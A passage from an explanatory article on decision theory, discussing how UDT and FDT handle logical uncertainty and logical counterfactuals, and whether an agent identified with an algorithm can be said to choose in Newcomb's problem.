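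Policies are harder to combine with logical uncertainty than actions are. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that was best by its prior. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on whether the thousandth digit of π is even, and the agent has already calculated the digit and lost. To judge the bet by its prior, the agent has to return to a state in which it was still uncertain about the digit. But an agent that knew so little mathematics might also be unable to work out which policy was best. Demski and Garrabrant worry more generally that UDT makes sense only if an agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, while real agents keep thinking of new possibilities.

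Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, identified this kind of reasoning, which they called logical counterfactuals, as a promising research direction. A more recent attempt, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), studies agents whose policies may be related to one another and to their environment. When one of these agents considers an action that its policy gives zero probability, it infers that it must be in a universe other than the actual one, and it predicts how others would act there. On this account, both players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each playing a best response to the other. But the model has to include the possible relations between the agents from the start, a limitation it shares with FDT's graph.

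Two essays suggest replacing impossible suppositions with possible ones. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers treating an agent's source code as dependent on its policy. An agent that imagines acting differently would then imagine having different code, rather than the same code giving a different output. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* argues that FDT still assumes f(x) = b when f(x) is really a. It proposes that an agent in Newcomb's problem should imagine a consistent world in which its past self was different, so the predictor made a different forecast.

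These proposals make deliberation look much more like a choice between types. They also avoid MacAskill's world without electrons, since an agent with different code is possible. But many programs take both boxes. As with the variant FDT′, the agent also still needs to know what else changes with its code, such as the forecast or a twin's choice.

### Whether an algorithm has a choice

Some two-boxers think all this work is a mistake, because it treats an agent as an algorithm and then asks what she should choose. If her algorithm settles what she will do, they say, she has no choice to make. She can discover that she is a one-boxer and be pleased about it, but she can't decide to have been a different algorithm. On their view, decision theory is supposed to advise someone who could still take any of her options until she acts.

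They can turn this into an argument for taking both boxes. If the agent's act is already fixed, what she thinks she is choosing makes no difference. If it isn't fixed, she should improve her position now by taking the extra $1,000. Either way, she loses nothing by resolving to take both. They also ask how anyone is supposed to become an FDT agent. Unless the agent was one from the start or committed herself before the forecast, it seems too late, and advising her to be one sounds like letting her make a commitment that the problem doesn't allow.

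FDT's defenders reply that the agent is the algorithm that picks the act, not someone who picks the algorithm. A calculator that adds 71 and 12 was always going to show 83, but it shows 83 because that is the sum. Similarly, it may have been true for years that an agent would take one box, but it is true because her reasons lead to that conclusion when she thinks them through. Her deliberation settles her algorithm's output. A copy of a person's mind running on a computer would weigh its reasons and make up its mind much as the person does, although every step would follow from the program.

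This answers the first half of the two-boxers' argument. Someone who says "If my act is fixed, it makes no difference what I choose" makes the same mistake as a student who decides not to study because he will either pass or fail. The student's result may be fixed, but it is fixed partly by whether he studies. An agent who stops deliberating because her act is already settled is still following her algorithm, which is one that gives up, and a good predictor would have foreseen that.

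It also helps that an agent normally doesn't know the output before working it out. If a predictor told her she would take one box, she could take both to prove him wrong. As with the notes in Bomb, a predictor can announce an accurate forecast only if she would go along with it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that he can still influence her by choosing which forecast to announce. But she determines how she would respond to each one, so he can choose only among the forecasts that her responses would make true.

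Someone who is open to persuasion at the boxes doesn't need to have become an FDT agent beforehand because, like the two-boxer who read the forum's arguments, she was already on her way to becoming a one-boxer. The defenders have less to offer someone who hears the argument for one-boxing and isn't convinced. Her deliberation also determines her output, which is to take both boxes. She can agree that she made a real choice by reasoning and still deny that her reasoning had any bearing on a forecast made the day before.
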